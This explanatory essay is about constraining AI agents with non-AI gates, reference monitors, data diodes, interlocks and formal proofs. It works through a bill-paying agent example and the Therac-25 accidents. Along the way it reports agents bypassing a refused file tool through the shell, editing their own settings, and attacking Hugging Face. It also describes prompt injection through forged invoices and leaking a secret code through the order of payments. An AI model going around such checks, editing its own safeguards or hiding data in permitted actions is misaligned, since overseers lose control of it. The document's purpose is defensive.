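# Verified non-AI tools as a check on AI agents: formal proof and hardware guarantees

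## What does it mean to check an AI agent with a tool that is not AI?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software or devices, such as by running code, sending messages or making payments. People who want to limit what an agent does can try to change the model, or they can put an ordinary program between the model and the systems it acts on. For example, an agent might pay a small firm's bills by reading invoices from an inbox, working out which ones are due and asking the bank to pay them. A short program between the agent and the bank could keep a running total of the day's payments and refuse any request that would push it above $1,000.

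The short program has learned nothing from data. It adds the requested amount to the total so far and compares the result with the cap. Then it either forwards the payment and records the new total, or does nothing. If the total starts at zero, and every payment that goes through leaves it at or below $1,000, then it can never exceed $1,000, whatever the agent asks for and in whatever order. (Strictly, one must add that amounts cannot be negative, or a "payment" of minus $500 would make room for more, and that the program handles requests one at a time. Gaps like these are easy to miss until somebody writes the rule down exactly.)

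Nobody can make that argument about the model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no line in it corresponds to "pay at most $1,000". Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, add a reason specific to language models. The firm's instructions and the text of an invoice reach the model as one stream, and the same learned function processes all of it. An invoice can therefore contain a sentence written to look like an order from the firm's owner, and the stream contains no unforgeable mark of where each sentence came from.

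They state this as a theorem: if a system separates commands from data by content alone, there is a non-zero probability that it will treat some hostile text as a command. Their proof is a sketch that relies more on the history of similar attacks on databases and web pages than on a derivation. They also say the theorem does not imply that every deployment will be compromised. For the bill-paying agent, it is enough to make the weaker point that training may make bad payments rare, but nobody can yet show that it makes them impossible.

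### Gates, specifications and what they rest on

The payment program is a gate, which is a program or device that every requested action must go through and that can allow or refuse it. Its specification states precisely what it must do or must never do, in this case "the payments forwarded in one day never add up to more than $1,000". Formal verification means using machine-checked mathematics to prove that a design or program meets its specification in every case the mathematical description covers. A tester tries a few hundred payment requests, while a proof covers every request within that description, including those nobody thought of.

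*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes the cycle a gate follows for each request from an agent. The gate suspends the request and computes the state that would result. If the policy forbids that state, the gate blocks the request, discards the projected state and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the action runs and the projected state becomes the current one. In the payment case, the state is a single number, the day's total.

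The gate must check the details of a request, not just its type. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. The command is routine unless it sets the number to zero, which shuts the service down. Similarly, a rule that lets the agent use the "pay" function doesn't prevent harmful payments, because the harm depends on the amount and the payee.

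The value of a proof about a gate depends partly on its trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the parts that nobody proved. For the payment cap, the trusted base includes the operating system under the gate, the clock that marks the end of each day, the software that checked the proof, and the specification itself. It does not include the AI model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), which verifies a small framework through which agents act, also leaves the model, its prompts and its training out of the trusted base.

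*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, instead counts the model's weights and standing instructions as part of the trusted base, even though it also calls the model an untrusted generator of code whose output needs validation before it runs. The disagreement mostly goes away once we specify what the trust is for. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* says that "A trusted system must be trusted for something". The model has to work if the goal is for the agent to pay the right bills, but not if the goal is to keep more than $1,000 from leaving the account today.

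Complete mediation means that every action must pass through the gate before it can reach the outside world. If the agent also has a web browser that is logged in to the bank, or can read the bank password from a file, it may be able to bypass even a flawless cap program. Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes complete mediation and does not prove it, so the guarantee does not cover effects that bypass the interface they modelled.

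It is also easy to overestimate how many of an agent's paths to the system a gate covers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system for agents, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the gate. In a rebuilt test, only 43 of the 59 paths listed did. The paper withdrew the original claim and now claims only that the gate covers the agent's tool calls. It also acknowledges six ungated paths at a lower layer of the system.

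### Anderson's reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to keep material of several secrecy levels on shared computers, though some users were not cleared to see all of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel on the problem. The panel worried most about what it called the malicious user, who has a legitimate account, can write and run any program, and so is not stopped by measures that only keep outsiders off the computer.

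Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An agent resembles the malicious user in that it holds real permissions and can often write and run its own programs. It can do harm even without bad intentions, since one forged invoice may be enough to mislead it.

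It matters that the check always runs, because any program that can skip it effectively becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model inside sealed containers. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but its shell, which runs typed commands, does not. In all five trials the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attack was needed, since the agent used the shell to complete its task. Five trials are few, but separate scripted runs showed that the shell could write the file regardless of the model's output.

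Protecting the gate from tampering means keeping its code, settings and records where the agent cannot write. In their most permissive mode, all three coding agents could edit their own settings files in every trial. Li and colleagues note that they showed only that the file was writable, not that the program then obeyed the change. The payment cap would need to run under a separate account, or better on a separate machine, and hold the only copy of the bank credentials.

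Anderson argued that the mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in all cases. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check whenever it did work on the user's behalf, which broke the first requirement. If the whole operating system is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times. A fifty-line payment cap is easily small enough to examine completely, but a language model acting as the monitor is far too large. Li and colleagues point out that a rule written into the agent's own instructions ("never pay more than $1,000") meets none of the three requirements.

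Anderson also saw that testing by hired attackers can show that a system has a flaw, but that if they find nothing, its security is still unknown. He therefore proposed in 1972 that builders prove that the program matches its design. He made clear that the reference monitor depends on, but does not ensure, that the system knows who its users are, that the building and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

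### Fail-safes that do not depend on the cause

Other branches of engineering have long relied on this kind of protection. Moon and Varshney point to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost, and to relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever raised it. Both devices work without diagnosing the fault. So does the payment cap, which blocks any payment that would break the limit, whether the agent misread an invoice, fell for a forgery or had some aim of its own.

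The comparison is a good one, but it makes a software gate look a little better than it is. A gate is a program running on other programs, and any of them can have bugs, while the rods need only gravity to fall. An agent that is refused may well try another route, as the coding agents did, and a reactor can't do that. Dropping the rods reliably makes a reactor safer, but refusing an action can do harm, for example if the cap blocks payment of an electricity bill and somebody needs the power.

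Just as a relief valve guards only against pressure, a spending cap limits only how much an agent spends. An agent under the cap could still send $900 a day to a fraudster, or $27,000 over thirty days. Bhattarai and Vu therefore distinguish authorization security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), and Dalrymple and colleagues, in their 2024 work on guaranteed safe AI, hope to extend proof well beyond such simple limits.

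### Two neighbouring approaches

Many products check an agent with a second AI model that reads each proposed action and approves or rejects it. Such a monitor can judge things that a cap cannot, such as whether an invoice looks fraudulent. Its weakness is that it reads text that the agent, or whoever has misled the agent, helped to write. Li and colleagues found that the AI monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI handle some failures well. Both blocked the action in all ten combinations tested when the underlying model's reply was broken or missing. But both monitors received the text of the action, and Codex CLI's monitor also received the agent's own justification. The researchers did not try to write text that would fool either monitor, so how easily that could be done is an open question. Bhattarai and Vu argue that such monitors make attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee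 to stop them. That seems right, so the monitors are worth using alongside a cap but do not replace it.

The other neighbouring field is the verification of neural networks themselves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest between the field's tools. Each tool receives a network and a formal specification, typically that no small change to the pixels of a given image will change the label the network assigns to it. A proof of this is a real theorem about the network, but it covers a region of inputs that somebody can write down in numbers. Checking the bill-paying agent this way would require a formula for "a legitimate invoice" that ranges over everything people might send to an inbox, and nobody has written one.

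### Why an unproved tool is a weak check

The experience of 2026 makes it harder to defend using a gate without a proof, even if careful programmers write it, colleagues review it, and it runs on operating systems that people have tested for decades.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe what it found in well-tested software. One flaw had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, had lasted 16 years, and every human reviewer and every automated tester had missed it. A third was in a program that keeps customers of a cloud service apart from each other, written in a language meant to rule out that class of mistake. (The model did not manage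 to turn this last one into a working attack.)

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, some without outside review, to 680 projects, and knew of 629 that the projects had patched.

Anthropic itself engaged the firms whose reviews produced the 94.2% rate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also cannot be extended to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, about the much smaller set of reviews finished by May. Echo warned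 that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so the rate may describe only the best candidates.

The model's severity ratings have held up less well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Help Net Security found that, of eight flaws with public identifiers that the model had called critical, one kept that rating.

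Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is even more sceptical. He objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details, and he denies that Mythos is better at this work than other models. He may be right about the other models, but that hardly helps the case for unproved tools, because if ordinary models find such flaws just as well, more people can find them. Even if every unreviewed candidate were worthless, several thousand confirmed flaws would remain, many of them in software that people had examined for years.

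Some of those flaws are in the tools people use to confine agents. Anthropic's public list includes a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines; a medium-severity flaw in runc, which starts the containers many agents run in; and high-severity flaws in the underlying Linux kernel. Agents can also break into systems themselves. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was evaluating had attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face that July.

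These flaws don't show that a fifty-line payment cap is likely to contain a mistake. Most of them were found in large programs that handle complicated data, and a program that adds two numbers and compares the result with a third has far less room for error. But the cap runs on an operating system, and whoever controls the operating system can rewrite the cap. This is why it is useful to have a proof of the underlying layer too, which the builders of the seL4 kernel set out to provide.

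## Which tools could constrain an agent, and what can each one stop?

A proof about a gate helps only if a gate can enforce the rule, and no gate can enforce certain reasonable-sounding rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a mechanism can enforce by following a system step by step and halting it when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The payment cap refuses a request and lets the agent continue, but Schneider points out that adding this option does not change which rules such mechanisms can enforce.

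The mechanism has a record of only the steps so far and the next step, with no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions for an enforceable rule from this. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on a comparison with other runs. A later step must never be able to repair a breach, because the system might stop before reaching it. And every breach must show up after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the mechanism would never have a basis for acting.

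A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens and any breach occurs at a definite moment. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, σ[..i]τ also breaks it for every continuation τ, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. No mechanism of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

### Three rules for one agent

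Suppose the bill-paying agent also answers customers' questions. The firm might want to stop it from sending messages to the outside after it has read a customer file. Schneider uses nearly the same rule as an example, and a gate can enforce it with a single bit of memory that records whether the agent has read a file. The gate allows everything until the agent reads one, and then blocks only messages to the outside.

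The hard part is defining "send". Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the rule holds only if the definition covers them all. For example, an agent can send information by looking up a web address that contains it, or by saving a file to a folder that outsiders can open. The bit must also last as long as the agent's memory. If the gate resets every night but the agent keeps its notes, the agent can read the file on Monday and write to a stranger on Tuesday.

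The firm might also want the agent to answer every customer eventually. No gate can enforce this, because however long the agent has been silent, it might still answer at the next step. "Answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a breach happens at a definite moment, but a gate can't enforce it either, since it can't stop time or write the answer. Schneider uses such a time limit to show that some safety properties are also unenforceable. If the limit is instead 100 steps of the agent's own work, a gate can enforce it by halting the agent after step 100, but the customer still won't have an answer.

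Finally, the firm might want the agent to leak nothing through its choice among permitted actions. Suppose the agent knows a six-digit code and can pay ten invoices in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders and only a million codes, so each code can have its own order. An accomplice who sees the order of the payments and has the same table matching orders to codes can look up the code.

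Each of those payments is permitted, and an honest agent might have paid the invoices in the same order by chance. The order leaks the code because the agent would have chosen a different order for a different code. Identifying the leak therefore requires comparing possible runs, but a gate can check only one. Schneider concludes that a ban on such leaks is not a property of single runs, so no gate can enforce exactly that ban.

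A gate can enforce a stricter rule that closes the channel. The firm could require the agent to make all payments at noon, in alphabetical order. The order and timing would then carry no information, but the choice of which invoices to pay still would. Stricter rules also forbid harmless behaviour, and the only rule that certainly closes every channel may be one that forbids the agent from doing anything.

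Schneider showed that when several such mechanisms run together, they enforce all of their rules at once. The firm can therefore write the payment cap and the message rule as separate small programs and prove each one correct on its own.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can hold an action back, release it later, or insert a new one, as well as allow it or halt the program. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce every safety property that a program can check, as long as doing nothing satisfies it, and that they can also enforce some non-safety properties.

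For example, the firm's rule might require a ledger entry for every payment. A run breaks this rule when the agent pays and complies again once the agent makes the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce it by accepting the payment from the agent but not passing it on to the bank until the agent makes the ledger entry, then releasing both. If the agent never makes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment.

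Ligatti and colleagues call rules of this kind renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when it returns to a rule-abiding state infinitely often. Some rules that require something to happen eventually qualify. In their example, a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit, and the monitor enforces this by withholding all the program's actions until the audit happens.

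This works only because a run in which nothing happens counts as obeying the rule, so it doesn't give the customer an answer. The monitor could block all other effects of an agent that never answers, or send a stock apology, but it can't make the agent write something useful. It doesn't help with the invoice order either, since this monitor also observes only one run.

A more practical limit is that the monitor can hold an action back only by making it look to the agent as if the action went through. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which the monitor can't hold back until a reply arrives, because no reply will come unless the email is sent. The ledger rule has the same problem if each entry must quote the bank's confirmation number, because the bank issues that number only after a real payment. Much of the work people want agents to do involves other people and other firms'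 systems, where faking the action does not work. The extra power is therefore most useful inside systems that the firm controls, such as for edits to a database.

### Seven tools compared

A payment cap is one of several tools that could limit an agent's actions. It is important to separate proof from testing when comparing them. For example, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a gate that let through none of the 96 test requests that plainly contradicted the server's records. That is a good result, but they wrote the test cases themselves.

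| Tool | What it enforces | Has anybody proved this for a real product? | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission gate, which checks each request | No request that breaks the written rule goes through | In part: Moon and Varshney verified a small framework, assuming complete mediation | Do harm with permitted requests, or use a path around the gate |
| Isolation kernel, the lowest layer of an operating system | Each program reaches only the memory and devices that its permissions cover | Yes, for seL4 on certain processors | Misuse whatever its permissions cover |
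| One-way data link | No data travels backwards | The maker of one certified product modelled the rule formally; a laboratory tested the hardware | Act freely on its own side, or use another connection |
| Key-holding chip with a rate limit, which signs requests with a secret key | The key stays inside the chip, and the chip signs only so many requests an hour | Mainly for research prototypes | Get harmful requests signed, up to the limit |
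| Physical interlock | A machine cannot do something dangerous unless a physical condition holds | Rarely: engineers mostly rely on inspection and tests | Do harm that the condition does not cover, or persuade a person to bypass it |
| Proof checker, which examines a program before it runs | No program runs without a valid proof that it obeys the rule | Yes, for some checkers | Do anything that the rule permits |
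| Chip with usage limits, which stops computing beyond a licensed allowance | The amount or kind of computing stays within the licence | No: these are mostly proposals | Do any harm that fits within the allowance, or use other chips |

Unlike the other tools, a proof checker works on the text of a program before the program runs. A proof can therefore cover all of the program's possible runs, so Schneider's limit does not apply. A proof could in principle establish that a program always answers, or that its output does not depend on a secret. But people must be able to reason about the program mathematically, which rules out the agent's own model. The approach suits short programs that the agent writes.

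Chips with usage limits are the furthest from practical use. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries cannot yet check one another's compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

### One-way data links

A one-way data link, or data diode, stops even leaks that no monitor can detect, because it leaves the agent no permitted actions to choose among in the protected direction.

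The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, from the Dutch company Fox Crypto, is a metal box that sits between two networks. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023), written by two of the company's architects, describes the path of the data. Light from the sending network arrives through a glass fibre. A photocell turns it into an electrical signal, which crosses the box to a light source that sends light through another fibre to the receiving network. No working part turns light from the receiving side back into a signal. The box contains no software, firmware or memory, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

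*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) records that the diode met the requirements of EAL7, the highest level in an international scheme for evaluating security products. The testing laboratory spent ten days trying to get a signal through the wrong way, and measured whether any leaked into the power supply. EAL7 also requires a formal model of the security rule, but the rule here is only that information may flow in one direction, so the model adds little. Most of the confidence comes from the physics and the measurements. Another manufacturer, Arbit, reports that its diode received the first such certificate under the German scheme.

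Ton calls the diode "critically dependent" on its surroundings. It must be the only kind of connection between the two networks, it must stand in a secure room, and nobody on the receiving network may control its power. The condition on power matters because the diode sends a carrier signal back to the sending network's equipment to set up the link. Anyone on the receiving side who could switch the diode off and on could interrupt and restore that signal, and so send a message backwards.

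A firm could put an agent on the receiving side of a data diode and feed it documents from the internet. The agent could read them all but not send anything out. However, a person eventually has to read its answers and act on them, and an answer that the person passes on can carry a hidden message, just as the order of the invoices can. A factory could also send its instrument readings through a diode to an agent that watches for faults. The agent could warn the operators but not change the controls. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list this kind of monitoring among the diode's uses.

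In both cases the diode passes data on without interpreting it, so an instruction planted in a document still reaches the agent. A diode is also no use to the bill-paying agent, which needs replies from the bank. Any exchange that requires the receiver to acknowledge a message fails across a diode, and the sender cannot tell over that link whether its data arrived.

### Physical interlocks and the Therac-25

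An interlock makes a dangerous operation physically impossible unless some condition holds. For example, opening a microwave oven's door breaks the circuit that powers the microwave source, whatever the oven's control program is doing.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when engineers replace hardware interlocks with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died.

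The Therac-25 could treat a patient with X-rays or with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient. In an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam off in that situation. The designers of the Therac-25 left most of this protection to the software.

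In the last of the six accidents, the program skipped its check of the turntable's position. It used a one-byte counter to record that the check was still needed, and added one to the counter on every pass through the set-up routine. A byte can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the counter went back to zero, which meant that no check was needed. The operator happened to press the button at that moment. Other accidents happened because the program missed a correction if the operator typed it quickly.

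Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's, but the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Accidents rarely offer such a good comparison, although the two machines also differed in other ways. Overconfidence in the software made matters worse. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, the first safety analysis of the machine left out the software, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

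A proof could have caught the Therac-25's counter error, provided that the mathematical model also gave the counter only one byte. But Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual. They write that most accidents involving computers come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought to include. A proof that the program meets its requirements does not remove such errors. An interlock between the turntable and the beam protects against both kinds of error, but only for the one hazard that its designers foresaw.

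In a thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. If an agent can reach that software, the interlock is just another gate, and its trusted base includes everything that a gate's does. A plain switch that cuts off a heater at 90 degrees is much harder for an agent to defeat. The agent could still ruin a batch of chemicals at 89 degrees, or talk a technician into disconnecting the switch.

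Interlocks also need a physical quantity to act on, which fraud doesn't have. Some cases lie in between, such as a machine that makes DNA to order, where the danger depends on the requested sequence.

### Inspecting the parts that AI must not control

Checking a machine like the Therac-25 would be easier if only a small, separate part of it could switch on the beam. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes building military machines this way. He uses "verification" in the arms-control sense of checking that a country is keeping to a treaty. His main example is a drone that must not fire without a human decision.

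Mittelsteadt proposes a way to check whether AI can control a drone's weapons without inspecting all of the drone's software. Many experts had assumed that a full inspection was necessary, since an AI program hidden anywhere might control the weapons, but no military would allow one and much of the code would be unintelligible. Under his method, most subsystems, such as fuel management, become quarantine zones, which the inspector cannot examine and assumes contain AI. The subsystem that releases the weapons becomes a verification zone, which the inspector may examine. The inspector then traces where that subsystem's instructions come from. The drone passes if they come only from a person, through parts that are also open to inspection, and fails if any can come from a quarantine zone.

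The builders can keep the zones apart either by leaving out any wire between them or by routing all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint is in effect a gate, and it is small for the same reason that Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small. The inspector does not need to understand the AI, because the argument that the zones are separate would hold even if the AI were hostile.

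An AI can still affect how a weapon is used through the data a checkpoint accepts. Mittelsteadt suggests that some checkpoints could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI while blocking its instruction to fire. A person would then pull the trigger, but the AI would strongly influence what the weapon hits. Tracing an instruction back to a human source shows who gave the order, but not whether that person did more than approve a machine's suggestion.

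A pass is also valid only for the day of the inspection, because the owner can change the software afterward. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character, and compare it with a new hash later. This works only if inspectors can trust the tool that computes the new hash. He also considers looking for AI chips instead of reading code, but recommends this only as an initial screen because ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though more slowly.

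Mittelsteadt admits that the subsystems of present machines are often too closely connected to divide like this, and he offers the scheme as a starting point for engineers. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for checking compliance with treaties on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort, largely because states guard these weapons so closely. Secrecy is much less of a problem when an organisation inspects its own equipment. A hospital that wants AI to plan radiation treatments could require the manufacturer to keep the beam controls in a separate unit, open that unit to the hospital's engineers, and show that the planning software cannot switch on the beam.

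## How does a proof show that a tool works as intended?

The Therac-25's counter went wrong because it ran out of room, and a payment cap can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the bill-paying agent may spend at most 100 euros a day, in whole euros, and the gate keeps the day's total in one byte (8 bits) of memory under the name *spent*. A byte's range of 0 to 255 looks like plenty for a total that should never pass 100. The obvious way to write the gate is:

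```
1  if spent + amount <= 100:
2      spent = spent + amount
3      forward the payment
4  else:
5      refuse
```

Suppose the agent has spent 90 euros and asks to pay 200. The true sum is 290, which does not fit in 8 bits. The computer drops the part that doesn't fit and keeps 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below the 100-euro limit, the gate forwards the payment. It also records 34 as the new total, so the agent appears to have 66 euros left after spending 290.

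Changing line 1 to `if amount <= 100 - spent` fixes this by subtracting before comparing. With 90 euros spent, the right-hand side is 10, so the gate rejects the 200 euros.

Whether the first version fails depends on the programming language. Go keeps the sum of two 8-bit numbers in 8 bits. Under its specification, such operations "discard high bits upon overflow", wording that dlsniper (2016), in *spec*, asked the developers to clarify. C widens small numbers before adding them, so the same line would compute 290 and refuse. But C's larger number types have the same problem, and SEI's *INT30-C. Ensure that unsigned integer operations do not wrap*, a rule from a coding standard, recommends a similar subtraction.

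A mistake of this kind once created 184,467,440,737.09551616 bitcoins. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* describes a transaction from August 2010 whose payments were so large that their sum overflowed, which led the program that checked transactions to accept it. In hundred-millionths of a bitcoin, the currency's smallest unit, the amount created is exactly 2⁶⁴, the point at which a 64-bit number wraps round to zero. The developers published a corrected version within five hours.

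### Proving the cap by induction

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The invariant here has to include the money that leaves the account, because that is what the firm cares about. Requiring only that *spent* always lies between 0 and 100 is not enough, since this is true of both the repaired gate and the broken one, where *spent* is 34 after the 200-euro payment.

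Let *paid* be the number of euros that the gate has really forwarded today. It is an ordinary whole number that exists only in the proof, so it never wraps round. The invariant is then:

*spent* = *paid*, and 0 ≤ *spent* ≤ 100.

At the start of the day both numbers are zero, so the invariant holds. Now assume that it holds when a request arrives, and follow the repaired program for any amount that 8 bits can hold:

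- Line 1 computes 100 − *spent*. Since *spent* is between 0 and 100, the difference is too, and nothing wraps. (If *spent* were 101, the difference would wrap round to 255 and the gate would accept any amount at all. The repair works only because the invariant holds.)
- Line 2 runs only if *amount* ≤ 100 − *spent*. Adding *spent* to both sides gives *spent* + *amount* ≤ 100. The sum therefore fits in 8 bits, and the computer stores the true value.
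- Line 3 forwards the payment, which raises *paid* by the same amount. So *spent* and *paid* are equal again, and both are still between 0 and 100.
- Line 5 changes neither number.

The invariant therefore holds after the first request, so it also holds after the second, and so on for any number of requests. This proof by induction shows that *paid* never exceeds 100.

The same argument fails for the original program at line 2. At that point we know only that the wrapped sum is at most 100, which doesn't imply that the true sum is. Anyone trying to complete the proof would have to look at cases where the two sums differ, and would find the bug.

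The argument also holds however the agent chooses the amount. Moon and Varshney apply the same approach to a whole agent framework, treating the AI as a source that may request any action of the types in their model.

### What testing would have found

At 8 bits, a computer can check a single request without algebra by trying all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of values for *spent* and *amount*, which takes only a moment. At 64 bits there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years. The proof hardly changes, because its only assumption about the size of the memory is that 100 fits.

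Random tests also become much less useful at 64 bits. If *spent* is 90, the broken gate wrongly accepts the 90 largest amounts, and if it is 50, the 50 largest. Across all values of *spent* from 0 to 100, that makes 5,050 bad combinations of *spent* and amount. At 8 bits, these are about a fifth of all possible combinations, so random testing would find the bug almost at once. At 64 bits there are still 5,050, but the chance that a random test hits one is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷.

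A good tester would try the largest possible amount, which reveals the bug if some money has already been spent. A tester who restarted the gate before each attempt would miss the bug, because the total spent would be zero and adding any allowed amount to zero can't make the sum wrap round.

A proof can miss a bug if it assumes that the computer's numbers have no size limit. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley published a version that he had proved correct and tested. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum, but in a list of a billion or so entries the sum could exceed the largest signed 32-bit number and turn negative. Bloch's first repair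 avoids this by subtracting before it adds. His separate repair for C was also unreliable, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader reported the problem.

Bloch concludes that proving a program correct isn't enough and that one must also test it. That is good advice, but the example supports a narrower conclusion, that a proof should cover the kind of numbers the program uses. Bentley's proof concerned ideal numbers, while his program used 32-bit ones. His tests missed the bug too, but a proof about 32-bit numbers would have caught it. SBV, a tool that reasons about fixed-size numbers, finds the overflow automatically when given the faulty line.

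### Model checkers, solvers and interactive provers

Nobody needs heavy machinery for a five-line gate, but the gate is a convenient way to see what each kind of tool does.

A model checker takes a description of a system's starting state and possible steps, then visits every state those steps can reach. People often write the description in a language called TLA+ and check it with a program called TLC. The repaired gate has only 101 reachable states, one for each value of *spent*, with 256 possible requests in each. If the description of the broken gate includes the wrap-around, TLC stops as soon as *paid* exceeds 100 and prints the requests that led there. Two requests are enough to cause this, such as 1 euro followed by 255.

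Model checkers are especially good at finding errors that depend on the order of events. Suppose two copies of the gate run at once and share a total. Both read a total of 0, approve a payment of 60 euros, and record a total of 60, although the agent has now spent 120. The induction above doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that the gate finishes one request before it starts the next. OpenClaw, an agent framework that people can use through chat messages, has TLA+ models of the same problem in its limit on pending requests. In one model, the check and the update form a single step, and the limit holds. In another, the developers deliberately let a second request run between the check and the update, and TLC finds the breach, which shows that TLC's test of the limit can fail.

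The search can take a long time. *Formal verification and trace evidence*, the documentation of a job-scheduling program, records a run in which TLC took 46 minutes to visit about 188 million states for a model with five jobs. People also have to learn to write the descriptions, and Amazon's accounts differ on how hard that is. In 2015 its engineers reported, in *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*, that colleagues at every level had learned TLA+ and got useful results within two or three weeks. About a decade later, Brooker and Desai wrote in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers had struggled with it once its use spread beyond the first teams. Amazon adopted P, a language that looks more like ordinary programming. The first TLA+ users were probably unusually keen, since some had learned it in their evenings and weekends.

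An automated solver such as Z3 takes a formula and searches for values that make it true. To check the gate, one writes a formula for the bad case, in which *spent* is at most 100, the gate's test passes, and the true sum is more than 100. The solver returns an example such as 90 and 200 for the broken gate, and reports that no such values exist for the repaired one. It uses logical deduction to rule out large groups of values together instead of trying every pair, so it can also handle the 64-bit gate.

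The user still had to supply part of the invariant, by telling the solver that *spent* is at most 100 when the request arrives. Solvers can also run for hours or stop without an answer on harder formulas, for instance when a program multiplies unknown numbers together. Many automatic program verifiers contain a solver. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz draw on a catalogue of more than 60 verifiers and note that merely installing one and giving it the right input has taken considerable expertise. They have written instructions that let AI coding agents choose and run the verifiers themselves.

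Solvers can also compare two sets of permissions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a language from Amazon for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule either permits or forbids something, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. To compare two sets of rules, a solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. A firm that had tidied up its agent's permissions could use this to check that it hadn't changed what the agent may do.

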